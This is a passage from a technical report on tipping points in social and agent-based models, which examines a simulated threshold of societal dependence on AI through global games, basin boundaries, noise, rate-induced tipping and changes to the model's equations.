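and staying out pays nothing. If q is above 1, investing pays even for someone who does it alone. If q is below 0, it never pays. For any q in between, both outcomes are equilibria. If everyone else invests, one more investor earns q, and if nobody else does, a lone investor loses 1 − q.

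Now suppose each person sees q with a small error and has no other information about it. (The numbers in this example were calculated for this report.) Someone who sees a value below 0 will stay out whatever the others do. Someone who sees exactly 0 knows that about half the others have seen a lower value and will stay out, so investing would lose at least a half. People who see a value slightly above 0 can work this out, so they stay out too. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, the first round of reasoning rules out investing for anyone who sees less than 0.064. The next round raises this limit to 0.116, the one after that to 0.160, and so on.

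The rounds stop at 0.5. Someone who sees a value k, and knows that everyone who sees a lower value stays out, can expect at most half the others to invest. Investing is then worth at most k − 0.5, which is negative when k is below 0.5. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where people who are certain to invest make investing safe for those who see slightly lower values, and it also stops at 0.5. Only one equilibrium remains, in which people invest if they see a value above 0.5 and stay out if they see a lower one. Smaller errors leave this equilibrium unchanged but make the response steeper, until in the limit the share of people investing jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 0.5.

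Private information therefore removes the dependence on history but not the jump. If everyone knew q exactly, a society where nobody invests could stay that way until q reached 1, and one where everybody invests could stay that way until q fell to 0. With private errors, both switch at 0.5, and returning q to its old value restores the old outcome.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proved in 1993 that the same happens in games with two players and two actions. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes their solution, known as risk dominance, as roughly the best response for a player who considers all behaviour by the other equally likely. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) extends the idea to economic models of coordination failure. *Morris-Shin and Global Games* (Angeletos, 2004) sets out a typical application, in which many agents simultaneously decide whether to attack a regime,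 such as a fixed exchange rate. With private information, the attack comes at a particular level of weakness in the regime, whereas models with perfect information allow a crisis over a wide range of conditions and leave its timing to arbitrary expectations.

### How general the single equilibrium is

The argument requires that people rely mainly on private information. Guimarães and Morris (2005) give an exact condition for a project that pays off if the share of people who invest reaches a required level. Everybody knows roughly what that level is, within a standard deviation of τ, and each person also has a private estimate with a standard deviation of σ. There is only one equilibrium whatever the project costs, if and only if

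σ ≤ √(2π) τ².

To rule out a second equilibrium, private estimates have to be accurate to within 0.025 if public information is accurate to within 0.1, and to within about 0.006 if public information is accurate to within 0.05 (own calculations). Each time the public error halves, the private error has to fall to a quarter. People weigh public news heavily because they know that others have seen it too, so it can coordinate them on either outcome. Good official statistics or a widely watched price can therefore bring back the multiple equilibria that private errors had removed.

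George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan showed that such public information can also arise within the game. In *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006), a government tries to prevent an attack, for example by raising interest rates. Everyone learns something from its decision about how strong it thinks it is, and this can bring back several equilibria. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007), people can attack repeatedly. When a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest. Together with new private information, this shared knowledge can allow several equilibria under conditions that guarantee a single one in a game played once. The regime's strength may then determine whether it falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

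This matters for tipping because most social change comes from repeated, public decisions. People who decide this year whether to learn a language or join a network can usually see roughly how many did so last year. A single switching point is most plausible when people decide suddenly and simultaneously, without knowing what others are choosing.

Another objection is that even if small changes to beliefs leave only one equilibrium, it need not be the one at 0.5. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that if a person could reasonably take an action in the original game, some arbitrarily small change to people's beliefs, including their beliefs about others' beliefs, makes it the only reasonable action. The investment game gives an idea of how this can happen. Suppose the private errors are at most 0.001, but everyone thinks that others' readings are on average about 0.0007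 higher than their own. Each person then expects 80% of the others to have a higher reading, and the switching point moves from 0.5 to 0.2. If everyone thinks that others' readings are 0.0007 lower on average, it moves to 0.8 (own calculations). Such a small bias would be very hard to detect, but it can move the threshold across most of the range in which both outcomes were possible.

Global games drop the special assumption of perfect common knowledge, which can leave a single equilibrium, but their predictions are fragile too. The location of the threshold depends on details of belief that nobody can measure. Anyone who quotes 0.5 as the point at which a real society will switch is assuming a particular and rather neat pattern of errors.

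Whether a society has one equilibrium or several can also depend on the kind of uncertainty people face. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) compares poor information with information whose quality people cannot judge. Ambiguous quality leads more people to choose an option with a fixed payoff, such as staying out of the project. If that option is also the best response when any share of investors seems equally likely, sufficiently ambiguous information leaves one equilibrium, whereas sufficiently poor information allows several.

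The most important question for a model of slow social change is probably whether people anticipate each other or react to each other. Suppose the project and the private errors of up to 0.05 are the same as before, but people can see how many others currently invest and can change their minds at any time. If nobody invests at the start, the first investors appear only when q passes 0.95. They attract more, and soon everybody invests. If q then falls, people keep investing until it drops below 0.05 (own calculation). The errors that left a single switching point at 0.5 when people had to anticipate each other now remove only 0.05 from each end of the range with two equilibria.

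Private information also cannot remove an equilibrium that rests on something other than expectations. A bank run ends if depositors become confident that others will leave their money in the bank, but a village that has lost its last boatbuilder cannot build a boat, however confident its people are that their neighbours would help. Applying the argument from global games to a society that has lost a skill requires showing that the society stays without it mainly because each person expects others not to relearn it, rather than because relearning takes teachers and years of practice.

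## Whether a simulated threshold is a bifurcation, a basin boundary or a steep curve

People in the AI-dependence model react to what others already do, so private information is unlikely to remove the model's two stable states. The threshold that Park and colleagues report, an AI capability K* of about 0.85, needs a separate check because it is the steepest point on the curve of average final capability, and every smooth curve that falls from a high level to a low one has such a point.

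A formula with no dynamics comes close to the simulated results. The S-shaped curve H = 1/(1 + exp(40(K − 0.86))) gives 0.60 at K = 0.85, 0.17 at 0.90 and 0.03 at 0.95 (own calculation), compared with simulated values of 0.594, 0.162 and 0.045. The formula has no second equilibrium and no bifurcation, so the shape of the simulated curve can't show that the model has either.

The steepness helps distinguish a jump from a smooth curve, though. The sweep used steps of 0.01 in K, so a complete jump from 1 to 0 between neighbouring points would have a slope of 100. Park and colleagues report a maximum of 12. Halving the step would double the measured slope of a real jump but leave that of a smooth curve near 12. Bramson lists inflection points among the things that modellers call tipping points, so K* could be called one, but an inflection point need not mark a change in a society's options.

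Park and colleagues attribute the gap between K* and the bifurcation at K = 1 to noise, but in their supplement they also report a threshold of 0.85 ± 0.03 in the equations without noise. Elsewhere in the supplement, they describe noise-free results that start from H = 0.95 and D = 0.02, in which capability stays near 1 for every K below 1. The starting point can explain why these two noise-free results differ, but noise cannot.

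### The starting point is enough

The following calculations were made for this reference, not by Park and colleagues. They use the paper's baseline values of 0.05 for the speed of learning (α), 0.03 for forgetting (β), and 0.5 for both the response to the AI's advantage (γ) and peer pressure (δ). They leave out noise, the small constant ε, and scope, which appears in the simulations but not in the printed equations.

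With these values, delegation grows until H reaches K + D. The simulations start near H = 0.8 and D = 0.1. If K is 0.85, K + D starts at 0.95, so delegation grows, and capability would have to reach at least 0.95 to stop it. But learning and forgetting balance at H = 0.933 when people delegate a tenth of their tasks, and at a lower H when they delegate more. Capability therefore never rises enough to stop delegation from growing, and the society ends in the dependent state without any random event.

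The same reasoning applies to every K above 0.833, since 0.833 + 0.1 = 0.933. At K = 0.70, however, H starts exactly at K + D, so delegation is momentarily constant while capability rises. Delegation then starts to shrink, and the society reaches full autonomy.

At K = 0.85, the saddle lies at H = 0.940 and D = 0.090. Any society that starts with less skill and more delegation than this is on the dependent side of the separatrix, and that includes the simulated society.

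Stepping the equations forward numerically shows where the outcome switches for this start and for two others:

| Starting capability H | Starting delegation D | Society becomes dependent if K is above about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Every row uses the same equations. A modeller who tried only one of these starting points would report a sharp critical AI capability, which could be almost anywhere between 0.75 and 1.

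The calculated switch for the simulated start is 0.75, well below the reported K* of 0.85. The simulations also include scope and a 5% chance of AI failure at each step, both of which probably protect skills and so raise the threshold. The calculation still shows that the starting point can produce a threshold of this kind.

The fixed starting point may also explain why K* moved so little when Park and colleagues changed the speeds of learning and forgetting. Capability can never exceed 1, so if γ and δ are equal, a society that starts with D = 0.1 must become dependent for every K above 0.90, however fast people learn or slowly they forget. Because the starting point limits how high K* can be, a narrow range of K* values is weaker evidence of a built-in threshold than it appears.

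Park and colleagues varied starting capability in one set of runs, but against scope rather than K. They found that the same parameters could lead to different outcomes and rightly took this as a sign of bistability. Repeating these runs with K in place of scope would show how much K* depends on the AI and how much on the society that receives it. If the starting point matters as much as the table suggests, a government could raise the threshold by improving skills or limiting delegation before AI improves, even if it has no influence over K.

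### Why noise rarely tips a large population

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) shows that a simple model of the Earth's energy balance can tip because of a bifurcation, noise or the rate at which conditions change. The same distinction applies to social models.

In the model of Park and colleagues at K = 0.85, noise would hardly ever tip a society that had already settled into autonomy. In a society that hardly uses AI, a person with full skills would have to reach a delegation share of about 0.2 before the share grew by itself. The noise in the simulation typically moves that share by only 0.01 or 0.02 from zero (own estimates). A move more than ten times as large is extremely unlikely within 200 steps, even among 100 people. Noise can still determine which state a society ends up in if it starts close to the separatrix.

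As with the two messaging apps, the wait for such an escape depends steeply on population size. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of 50 people who can all see each other. Each person is either active or inactive, for example in a protest. At each step, people switch with probability 0.7 if at least half of the others are in the opposite state, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. The group stays mostly inactive for a long time, then suddenly becomes mostly active, and later switches back.

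These rules make the waiting time easy to calculate. While most people are inactive, an inactive person becomes active with probability 0.3, and an active person stays active with probability 0.3. The number of active people at the next step is therefore what one would get by tossing a biased coin for each person. The group switches when about half of the coins happen to come up active at once:

| Group size | Average wait for a switch, in steps (own calculations) |
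|---|---|
| 50 | 600 |
| 100 | 64,000 |
| 200 | 540 million |

Each additional 50 people multiplies the wait by about 100, because a larger group needs more independent coincidences at the same moment, and their probabilities multiply.

This holds far beyond the example. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016) reviews methods for calculating such waits in populations that grow, shrink or switch at random, and finds that the escape rate becomes exponentially small as population size increases. According to *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* (2009), the rate depends mainly on the flow across the barrier rather than on what lies beyond it. Extinction can therefore take as long as a move to another stable state, so the waiting time is little help in judging whether the change would be permanent.

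A reversible switch can also look permanent if switching back takes a long time. *Noise driven unlimited population growth* (2008) describes a population that switches between two states. If it starts in one of them, then for an exponentially long period it may cross to the other but has a negligible chance of crossing back. Anyone who stops a simulation during this period will see change in only one direction.

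Whether noise can tip a population depends on how many people have to change together, which may be far fewer than the whole population. Helfmann and colleagues also divided people into groups of 20 to 25, with many connections inside each group and few between groups. A single group can tip by chance and make its neighbours more likely to follow. A country of millions might therefore tip through noise if new habits can take hold in a school or an office and spread from there, but this is unlikely if everyone responds to the national average. Park and colleagues connected all 100 people to each other, so their model cannot show this group-by-group spread.

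### When conditions change too fast

In rate-induced tipping, a system falls so far behind its moving equilibrium that it crosses the basin boundary, even if the equilibrium never disappears.

Börner and Dijkstra demonstrate this with one equation, in which a fold occurs when the outside pressure F reaches 1. They raised F from 0 to 0.7 and then held it there. The system kept up with its equilibrium when the rise took 200 units of time but tipped when it took 143, although F stopped well short of the fold both times.

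The positions of the equilibria, calculated here from their formula, explain why. At F = 0 the system rests at x = 3. At F = 0.7 the stable equilibrium is at 4.65, and the hilltop that marks the edge of its basin is at 3.55, so a system still at 3 would be outside the basin. To stay inside, the system has to pass 3.55 before the hilltop gets there, and whether it does depends on how fast F rises.

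*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) traces the first examples of rate-induced tipping to ecology and raises the possibility that most tipping observed in nature is of this type. It also finds models with several critical rates. A system can tip at some rates of change but not at others, so there may be no single safe speed limit.

In the AI-dependence model, the autonomous state stays at H = 1 and D = 0 whatever K is, so a society that has settled there doesn't have to adjust when K changes. But a society that is still learning can become dependent if K rises too soon, because the saddle moves towards it as K rises. Suppose a society starts at H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, and K later jumps from 0.70 to 0.85. If the jump comes after 20 steps, people have become skilled enough to stay autonomous, but if it comes after 15, they become dependent (own calculation with the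 same noise-free equations).

Park and colleagues hold K fixed during each run. They acknowledge that real AI capability rises over time and expect that including this would speed up the move to dependence. The example suggests that the effect would depend on how quickly K rises. A slow rise from a low K could even help, because people would gain skills before AI became good enough to tempt them.

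### A procedure for finding the source

A modeller who finds an abrupt change in a parameter sweep can narrow down its cause with seven checks, most of which only require rerunning the program with different settings.

Modellers can first repeat the sweep from several initial conditions. If the threshold moves, it is at least partly a basin boundary, and they should report it together with the initial conditions used.

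Sweeping the parameter up and then down, starting each run from the previous run's final state, also helps tell these cases apart. A fold shows hysteresis, while a steep but smooth response follows the same curve in both directions. A threshold that appears only because every run starts from the same state disappears, since the population has settled well inside its basin before the boundary reaches that state. In the AI-dependence equations, capability would stay near 1 as K rose until K was close to 1, and near 0 as K fell all the way back. The supplement describes these two branches. Each step has to last long enough for the population to settle, or the sweep will show spurious hysteresis. Delegation also has to stay slightly above zero so that it can grow.

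Longer runs show whether the reported outcomes are final. In the noise-free equations with K = 0.96, a society that starts at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 eventually becomes dependent, but its capability is still above 0.9 after 150 steps (own calculation). A modeller who stopped there would count it as safe. Longer runs also give random shocks more time to act, so a threshold caused by noise moves to milder conditions. The size of the committed minority that Shymanski and colleagues measured shifts in this way.

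Enlarging the population is probably the most useful check on K*. If noise causes the gap between 0.85 and 1, simulating 10,000 people instead of 100 should move the threshold towards 1, at least if everyone still responds to the overall average. If the starting point causes the gap, the threshold should hardly move.

Removing the noise tests the same explanation more directly. Reducing it in stages is better than switching it off at once, because a model without noise can rest on an unstable equilibrium where no real society would stay. If the threshold at 0.85 also appears in the noise-free equations, as the supplement reports, noise is not needed to produce it.

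Very different sets of final states can have the same average, so a modeller should also plot their distribution. Average capability at K = 0.85 is 0.594. Everyone might end up near that value, which would suggest a gradual decline, or about 60% might end up near 0.95 and the rest near 0.05, which would suggest a split between two basins. Two peaks near a threshold are good evidence of bistability if the runs are long enough and the people in them are alike. A single peak is weak evidence against it, because every run may have started in the same basin.

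The remaining check is to follow the equilibria as the parameter changes. The modeller finds a state in which all rates of change are zero, changes the parameter slightly, and uses the old state as the first guess for the new one. Unlike ordinary simulation, this also finds unstable equilibria, where runs never settle. In the AI-dependence equations, the saddle moves from H = 0.874 and D = 0.174 at K = 0.70 to H = 0.940 and D = 0.090 at K = 0.85, then to H = 0.981 and D = 0.031 at K = 0.95 (own calculations). No equilibrium appears, disappears or changes stability over this range, so 0.85 is not a bifurcation of these equations.

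Agent-based models often have no equations to solve in this way. Helfmann and colleagues first reduce such a model to a few variables that capture most of its behaviour. They then use simulated data to estimate, for each state, the probability that the model will reach one region before another. The states where this probability is about one half form a practical substitute for the separatrix.

The table summarises what each check should show if a single source is responsible for the sharp change:

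| Check | Bifurcation | Basin boundary that passes a fixed start | Noise | Steep but smooth response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other starting points | Stays for starts in the same basin | Moves | Stays if runs settle first | Stays |
| Sweep up and down | At a fold, jumps at two different values | Jump at the old value disappears | Jumps move closer together in slower sweeps | Same curve both ways |
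| Longer runs | Stays | Stays | Comes earlier | Stays |
| Larger population | Stays | Stays | Moves towards the bifurcation | Stays |
| Less noise | Stays | Stays | Moves towards the bifurcation | Stays |
| Distribution of outcomes | Two peaks at most near the jump | Two peaks if starts fall on both sides | Two peaks | One peak |
| Following equilibria | One vanishes or changes stability | Unstable equilibrium or separatrix passes the start | Nothing changes at the threshold | One equilibrium that moves quickly |

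A threshold in a real model can have several sources. A small population that starts near a separatrix may respond to more noise, to longer runs and to a different start, and the checks then show how much each source contributes.

### Sharp changes made by the simulation's rules

A model can pass all of these checks and still have a threshold that comes from the way the program works. Galán and colleagues distinguish errors, where the program does something the modeller did not intend, from artifacts, where it does what the modeller intended but a seemingly unimportant assumption produces the main result. For example, if a modeller puts people on a square grid only because the model has to place them somewhere, a result that depends on the grid is an artifact.

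The best-known dispute of this kind is about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on a grid and let each play against its neighbours. After every round, each player copied the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors survived side by side in constantly changing patterns, and for some payoffs the share of cooperators always approached the same value. This seemed to show that playing only against neighbours is enough to sustain cooperation.

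In Nowak and May's simulation, all players changed strategy at the same instant. Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that most societies have no clock that makes everyone act together. They placed a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators. Simultaneous updating produced Nowak and May's pattern after 217 rounds, but when one player changed at a time, everyone was defecting within about 100 rounds.

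The scores may explain why timing matters so much (own calculation with Nowak and May's payoffs). Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.9 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Each player's score includes a game against itself. Along a straight border between defectors and cooperators, each defector scores 5.7 and each cooperator 6, so cooperators can replace defectors. But a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 9.5, while a cooperator scores at most 9, when all its neighbours cooperate. Simultaneous changes keep producing straight borders, while changes at random times make the borders ragged and expose more cooperators to such defectors.

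Nowak and May replied that cooperators and defectors also coexist in continuous time, over a wide range of payoffs. They found the same when players were scattered at random instead of placed on a grid, and when the highest scorer did not always win. The two findings are compatible, because Huberman and Glance showed that simultaneous updating produced the result in the case they tested, and Nowak and May showed that it is not necessary in general. Whether a particular society would sustain cooperation depends on its payoffs and on when people act.

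Real timing usually lies between fully simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation returned when players acted one at a time but responded to out-of-date scores, and that longer delays produced more cooperation. Grilo and Correia, in *Asynchronous Stochastic Dynamics and the Spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, argue that modellers should also test intermediate degrees of simultaneity. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, report evidence that the game has a first-order transition, or abrupt jump, when updating is partly simultaneous. A modeller who tests only the two extremes could therefore miss a sharp change between them.

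An artifact can also hide complicated behaviour. In *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) studied when a group reaches consensus and when it splits into camps. In their model, each person repeatedly adopts the average of all opinions within a certain distance of their own. Their analysis suggested that the outcome changes smoothly as this distance increases. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) wrote that he and Krause had completely overlooked how wild, chaotic and non-monotonic the transitions are. Non-monotonic means that increasing the distance does not always bring a group closer to agreement.

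Better arithmetic is part of the remedy. Computers usually store decimals with tiny rounding errors, and a model with a sharp cut-off can turn such an error into a large difference. Suppose two people hold opinions 0.7 and 0.8 and listen to anyone within 0.1. They should listen to each other, but with standard rounding 0.8 − 0.7 comes out slightly above 0.1, so they don't. People with opinions 0.2 and 0.3 do listen to each other, because 0.3 − 0.2 comes out slightly below 0.1 (own example). One missing connection can be enough to split a group. Hegselmann concludes that the model requires exact fractions, which ordinary computers can handle.

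The simulation by Park and colleagues has no such cut-off between people, and its step length causes no false oscillations at the baseline values. After adding noise, however, the program resets any H above 1 to 1 and any D below 0 to 0. These two rules are worth checking because, near full autonomy, they remove the noise that points away from dependence and keep the noise that points towards it. By my rough estimate, this holds average capability near 0.98 and average delegation near 0.01. Delegation would then start to spread at a K of about 0.97 instead of 1, even if nobody crossed a separatrix by chance.

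The other rule is the order of events. In the printed description, each step ends with a check for AI failure, and a failure sets everyone's D to zero. If D stays at zero afterwards, delegation has to regrow from noise about every 20 steps, too slowly to produce the collapse reported at K = 0.90. If D returns to its old value before the next step, a failure forces nobody to practise, because people have already worked or delegated in that step. Neither reading fits both the collapse and the reported benefit of failures (own analysis with the baseline values). The program presumably checks for failures first and restores D afterwards. Park and colleagues have published their code, so readers can check which order it uses and whether K* depends on it.

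## Whether AI-dependence thresholds survive changes to the equations

Park and colleagues call K* a structural feature of any system with their kind of learning and forgetting, because it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 in their parameter sweeps. But a threshold can persist through any number of parameter sweeps and still depend on the exact form of the equations, as the endless cycles of the predator-prey model do. In the published equations, the bifurcation stays at K = 1 whatever the speeds of learning, forgetting, delegation and peer pressure. A small extra term moves it, which sweeping those speeds could not show.

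The published ranges are also less informative than they look. The supplement gives a K* between 0.865 and 0.915 for learning speeds from 0.02 to 0.10, and between 0.865 and 0.925 for scope from 0.3 to 0.9. Both sweeps include the baseline values, where K* is supposed to be about 0.85, but both ranges start above that. According to a note in the supplement, the ranges come from an earlier sweep with different baseline values.

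A system with the same learning and forgetting need not have a threshold. (Unless a source is named, the derivations and numbers from here on are this report's own calculations.) Suppose people delegate a share of their tasks equal to half of K, regardless of their own skill or what others do. With the baseline rates, capability settles at 0.56 for K = 0.85, 0.51 for K = 0.90 and 0.46 for K = 0.95, which is a serious but gradual loss. The sharp change in the original model therefore depends on how people decide to delegate, so the delegation equation is the one to vary.

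### Adding people who start on their own

Both terms in the delegation equation contain the factor D, so nobody starts to delegate unless someone already does. That would be right for measles, which people catch from each other, but a person can try a chatbot out of curiosity or get AI answers from a product they already use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* gives Google Search as an example of such a product.

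Park and colleagues write that their peer-pressure term follows the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread. In Frank Bass's 1969 model, some new buyers imitate others and some buy unprompted. The AI-dependence equations include only the imitators.

Let n be the rate of unprompted adoption, meaning the share of the tasks people still do themselves that they hand over at each step for no other reason. If everyone is alike, the delegation equation becomes

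D′ = (1 − D)(n + γ(K − H)D + δD²).

Near full autonomy, learning balances forgetting when the missing capability, 1 − H, is about (β/α)D. At the baseline values, delegating 1% of tasks costs about 0.6% of capability. Substituting this into the second bracket and setting it to zero gives the equilibria:

n − γ(1 − K)D + (γβ/α + δ)D² = 0.

For small n this has two solutions. The lower one is a stable state with a little delegation and nearly full capability, and the upper one is the saddle. As K rises they approach each other, and they meet when the quadratic has a single solution, at

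K = 1 − 2√((γβ/α + δ)n)/γ.

That is a fold. The baseline values are α = 0.05, β = 0.03 and γ = δ = 0.5, so the bracket γβ/α + δ equals 0.8. The formula puts the fold at 0.964 for n = 0.0001 and at 0.887 for n = 0.001. The table uses the equilibria without the approximation, which makes little difference until n is large:

| Unprompted adoption n, per step | Fold at K = | Delegation just before the jump | Capability just before the jump |
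|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.989 | 0.4% | 0.998 |
| 0.0001 | 0.964 | 1.1% | 0.993 |
| 0.001 | 0.886 | 3.5% | 0.978 |
| 0.01 | 0.634 | 11% | 0.93 |

So the threshold survives, and it becomes more serious in one respect, because it now applies to every society. In the original equations, a society with exactly zero delegation stays autonomous at any K, even above 1. With unprompted adoption, the nearly autonomous state disappears once K passes the fold, and capability drops from about 0.98 (for n = 0.001) to practically nothing. Lowering K again does not reverse the drop, because the dependent state is stable at every K.

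In the earlier population model, by contrast, a small inflow removed the threshold because the squared term had the opposite sign. Crowding slows a population's growth, whereas delegation here makes further delegation more attractive, through both lost skill (γβ/α) and peer pressure (δ). The bracket is positive for all positive parameter values. Park and colleagues therefore have good reason to expect a sudden change rather than a gradual one, as long as their delegation equation is roughly right.

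The evidence for where the threshold lies is much weaker. The shift grows with the square root of n, the size of the added term, so even very small values have a disproportionately large effect. At n = 0.0001, the threshold moves by about 360 times n. With n at 0.001, raising the forgetting rate tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.10, moves the threshold from 0.90 to 0.84. Raising n tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, moves it further, from 0.96 to 0.89, but the sweeps never varied n. The simulation does accidentally include something similar, because its rule against negative delegation turns some of the random noise into new delegation.

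Whether n = 0.001 is large or small depends on how long a step lasts. At baseline, a person who delegates everything forgets 3% of a skill per step. For the endoscopists whose forgetting Park and colleagues estimated at 2% a week, a step is about a week and a half, so n = 0.001 means that people hand over about 3.5% of their remaining tasks per year unprompted. For airline pilots, who forget about 0.2% a month, a step lasts 15 months and the same n is less than 0.1% a year. Rates of this size seem quite possible for AI, and would be hard to measure precisely enough to tell 0.0001 from 0.001.

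Some other changes to the equations' form matter less. People presumably delegate the tasks that suit AI best first, so its advantage should shrink as they delegate more. If its quality falls evenly from K on the first task to K − 1 on the last, the decline exactly cancels peer pressure at the baseline values. Yet for n = 0.001 the fold only moves from 0.886 to 0.929, because the remaining feedback, through lost skill, is enough to produce it.

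### Where the benchmark scores fall

The threshold's location matters more if AI systems are close to it. To estimate how close they are, Park and colleagues divide a model's score on a test by the score of human experts, cap the result at 1, and average over four tests: general knowledge (MMLU), short programming problems (HumanEval), the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. This average is their estimate of K, and it rises from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 to 0.86 for GPT-4, both from March 2023. They conclude that AI entered the critical region within one generation of models.

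The unfolded equations give a different answer for each value of n:

| Model | Estimated K | Past the fold if n is above about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 0.94 | 0.00028 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.00012 |

If n is 0.001, GPT-4 was short of the fold and GPT-4o was past it, but if n is 0.0001, none of these models reached it. So we can't tell from an estimate of K whether a society has passed the threshold unless we also estimate n. The table applies to a society that has settled near autonomy. One that starts with less skill or more delegation can become dependent at a lower K, as in the simulations.

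GPT-4's estimated K of 0.86 is an average over four exams, including 0.67 for programming and 1.00 for medicine, but people decide whether to delegate a particular piece of work. Park and colleagues acknowledge that one disputed result could change the verdict, since a re-evaluation of GPT-4's bar exam lowers its average to 0.83, just below their K*. They also treat all the values as upper bounds, because benchmarks may overstate how well a model does real work.

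Because the average is capped at 1, every model that scores at least as well as GPT-4.1 falls between 0.96 and 1, where very small values of n decide the outcome. The cap also gives a system that barely matches experts on all four tests the same K as one that far surpasses them, although in the delegation equation a larger advantage should make people hand over tasks faster. In the original equations, the bifurcation occurs at an average of exactly 1, so the cap prevents any AI from being measured beyond it.

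None of this reduces the danger. An unprompted adoption rate of 0.002 would put the fold at about 0.84, lower than the K* that Park and colleagues report. Their warning could be right, or even too mild, but comparing benchmark scores with 0.85 adds little support for it.

### Peer pressure that runs only one way

A model that gives strange results in an extreme case often has a term with the wrong form. The dependent state is stable because a small return to practice shrinks at the rate γK + δ. If K is 0, the AI can do nothing, but the rate is still δ, so peer pressure alone keeps everyone delegating. With K = 0 and the other parameters at baseline, the saddle lies where capability and delegation are both about 0.47. A society with a capability of 0.4 that delegates 60% of its tasks would end up delegating all of them to an AI that can't do any, and would forget how to do them itself.

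Real people would notice that the work was not getting done. One fix is to replace δ with δK, so that peer pressure depends on how good the AI is. The pull towards dependence then falls to zero as K approaches 0. The change has little effect near the upper threshold, where K is already close to 1. For n = 0.001, the fold moves from 0.886 to 0.890. The odd result at K = 0 is therefore no reason to doubt the threshold.

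The pressure in the same term is also never negative, which has larger consequences. A person feels pushed to use AI when all their colleagues use it, but feels no push either way when none of them do. But conformity usually works in both directions, as in the models of riots and messaging apps. In some offices and schools, for example, colleagues or classmates regard handing work to AI as cheating.

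Suppose the pressure is δ(D̄ − ½) instead of δD̄. It has the same range as before, from the case where nobody delegates to the case where everybody does, but it now discourages delegation when fewer than half of all tasks go to AI. At the baseline values, γ and δ are equal, so the change has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 from K throughout the model. Every threshold moves up by 0.5:

| Threshold | Pressure only towards AI | Pressure both ways |
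|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation in the equations without unprompted adoption | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Switch for a society that starts at H = 0.8 and D = 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Fold if n = 0.001 | 0.886 | 1.386 |

If K cannot exceed 1, none of the thresholds in the last column can be reached, so a society that starts like the simulated one keeps its skills even if AI matches its best experts. A nearly autonomous state would disappear at K = 1 or below only if n exceeded about 0.018. The dependent state is still stable, though, so a society that already delegates most of its work could remain dependent.

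Park and colleagues varied δ, the strength of peer pressure, from 0 to 2 and found that K* stayed between 0.845 and 0.895. They concluded that pressure mainly sharpens the transition. They did not vary the direction of the pressure, which turns out to matter far more than its strength. If non-users influence others about as much as users do, much of the case for a threshold at current levels of AI disappears, but if non-users have no influence, the original form is adequate. Neither assumption is obviously true, and non-users' influence may differ between a law firm and a primary school.

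### Reinforcement in a model of contagion

The same kind of test applies to models in which AI use spreads by contagion. The equation below is a stand-in for the model in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, with coupled and dependent users merged into one group:

x′ = bx(1 − x)(1 + wx) − x

This model replaces the recruitment rate b in the earlier contagion model of AI use with b(1 + wx), where x is the share of users and w measures collective reinforcement. If nearly everyone uses AI, each user is 1 + w times as persuasive as when hardly anyone does.

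At an equilibrium other than x = 0, the factor b(1 − x)(1 + wx) must equal 1. If w is 1 or less, this product falls as x rises, so it equals 1 at no more than one level of use, and that level grows gradually from zero as b passes 1. If w is above 1, the product first rises with x, and two levels of use satisfy the condition over a range of b. The lower one is unstable, and the two vanish in a fold at b = 4w/(1 + w)². For w = 4 the fold is at b = 0.64, so the equation is bistable for b between 0.64 and 1. When b rises past 1, use jumps from zero to 75%. When b falls again, use shrinks to 37.5% and then collapses to zero at b = 0.64.

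Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion*, analyse the same mechanism on networks, and their formula for the fold gives the same 0.64 for a uniform network. They also simulate random, highly unequal and real collaboration networks, starting each from low and high levels of use. Both starts lead to the same result when reinforcement is weak, but to different results over a range of transmission rates when it is strong. This is good evidence that the bistability does not depend on everyone being connected to everyone else.

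Next, let non-users also start on their own, which adds n(1 − x) to the equation. The table shows how this and weaker reinforcement affect the range of b with two stable equilibria:

| Reinforcement w | Bistable range of b if n = 0 | Bistable range if n = 0.001 | No threshold left if n is above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.89 to 1 | 0.89 to 0.94 | 0.008 |
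| 1.5 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.955 to 0.961 | 0.002 |
| 1 or less | none | none | any value |

A little unprompted adoption makes the jump happen earlier, as in the AI-dependence model. A larger amount removes the jump, which never happens in that model. At w = 4 and n above 0.037, use rises continuously with b, because enough people start using AI on their own to carry the population through the range where it would otherwise need a push. As n rises toward 0.037, the jump also gets smaller, because a substantial minority already uses AI before it happens.

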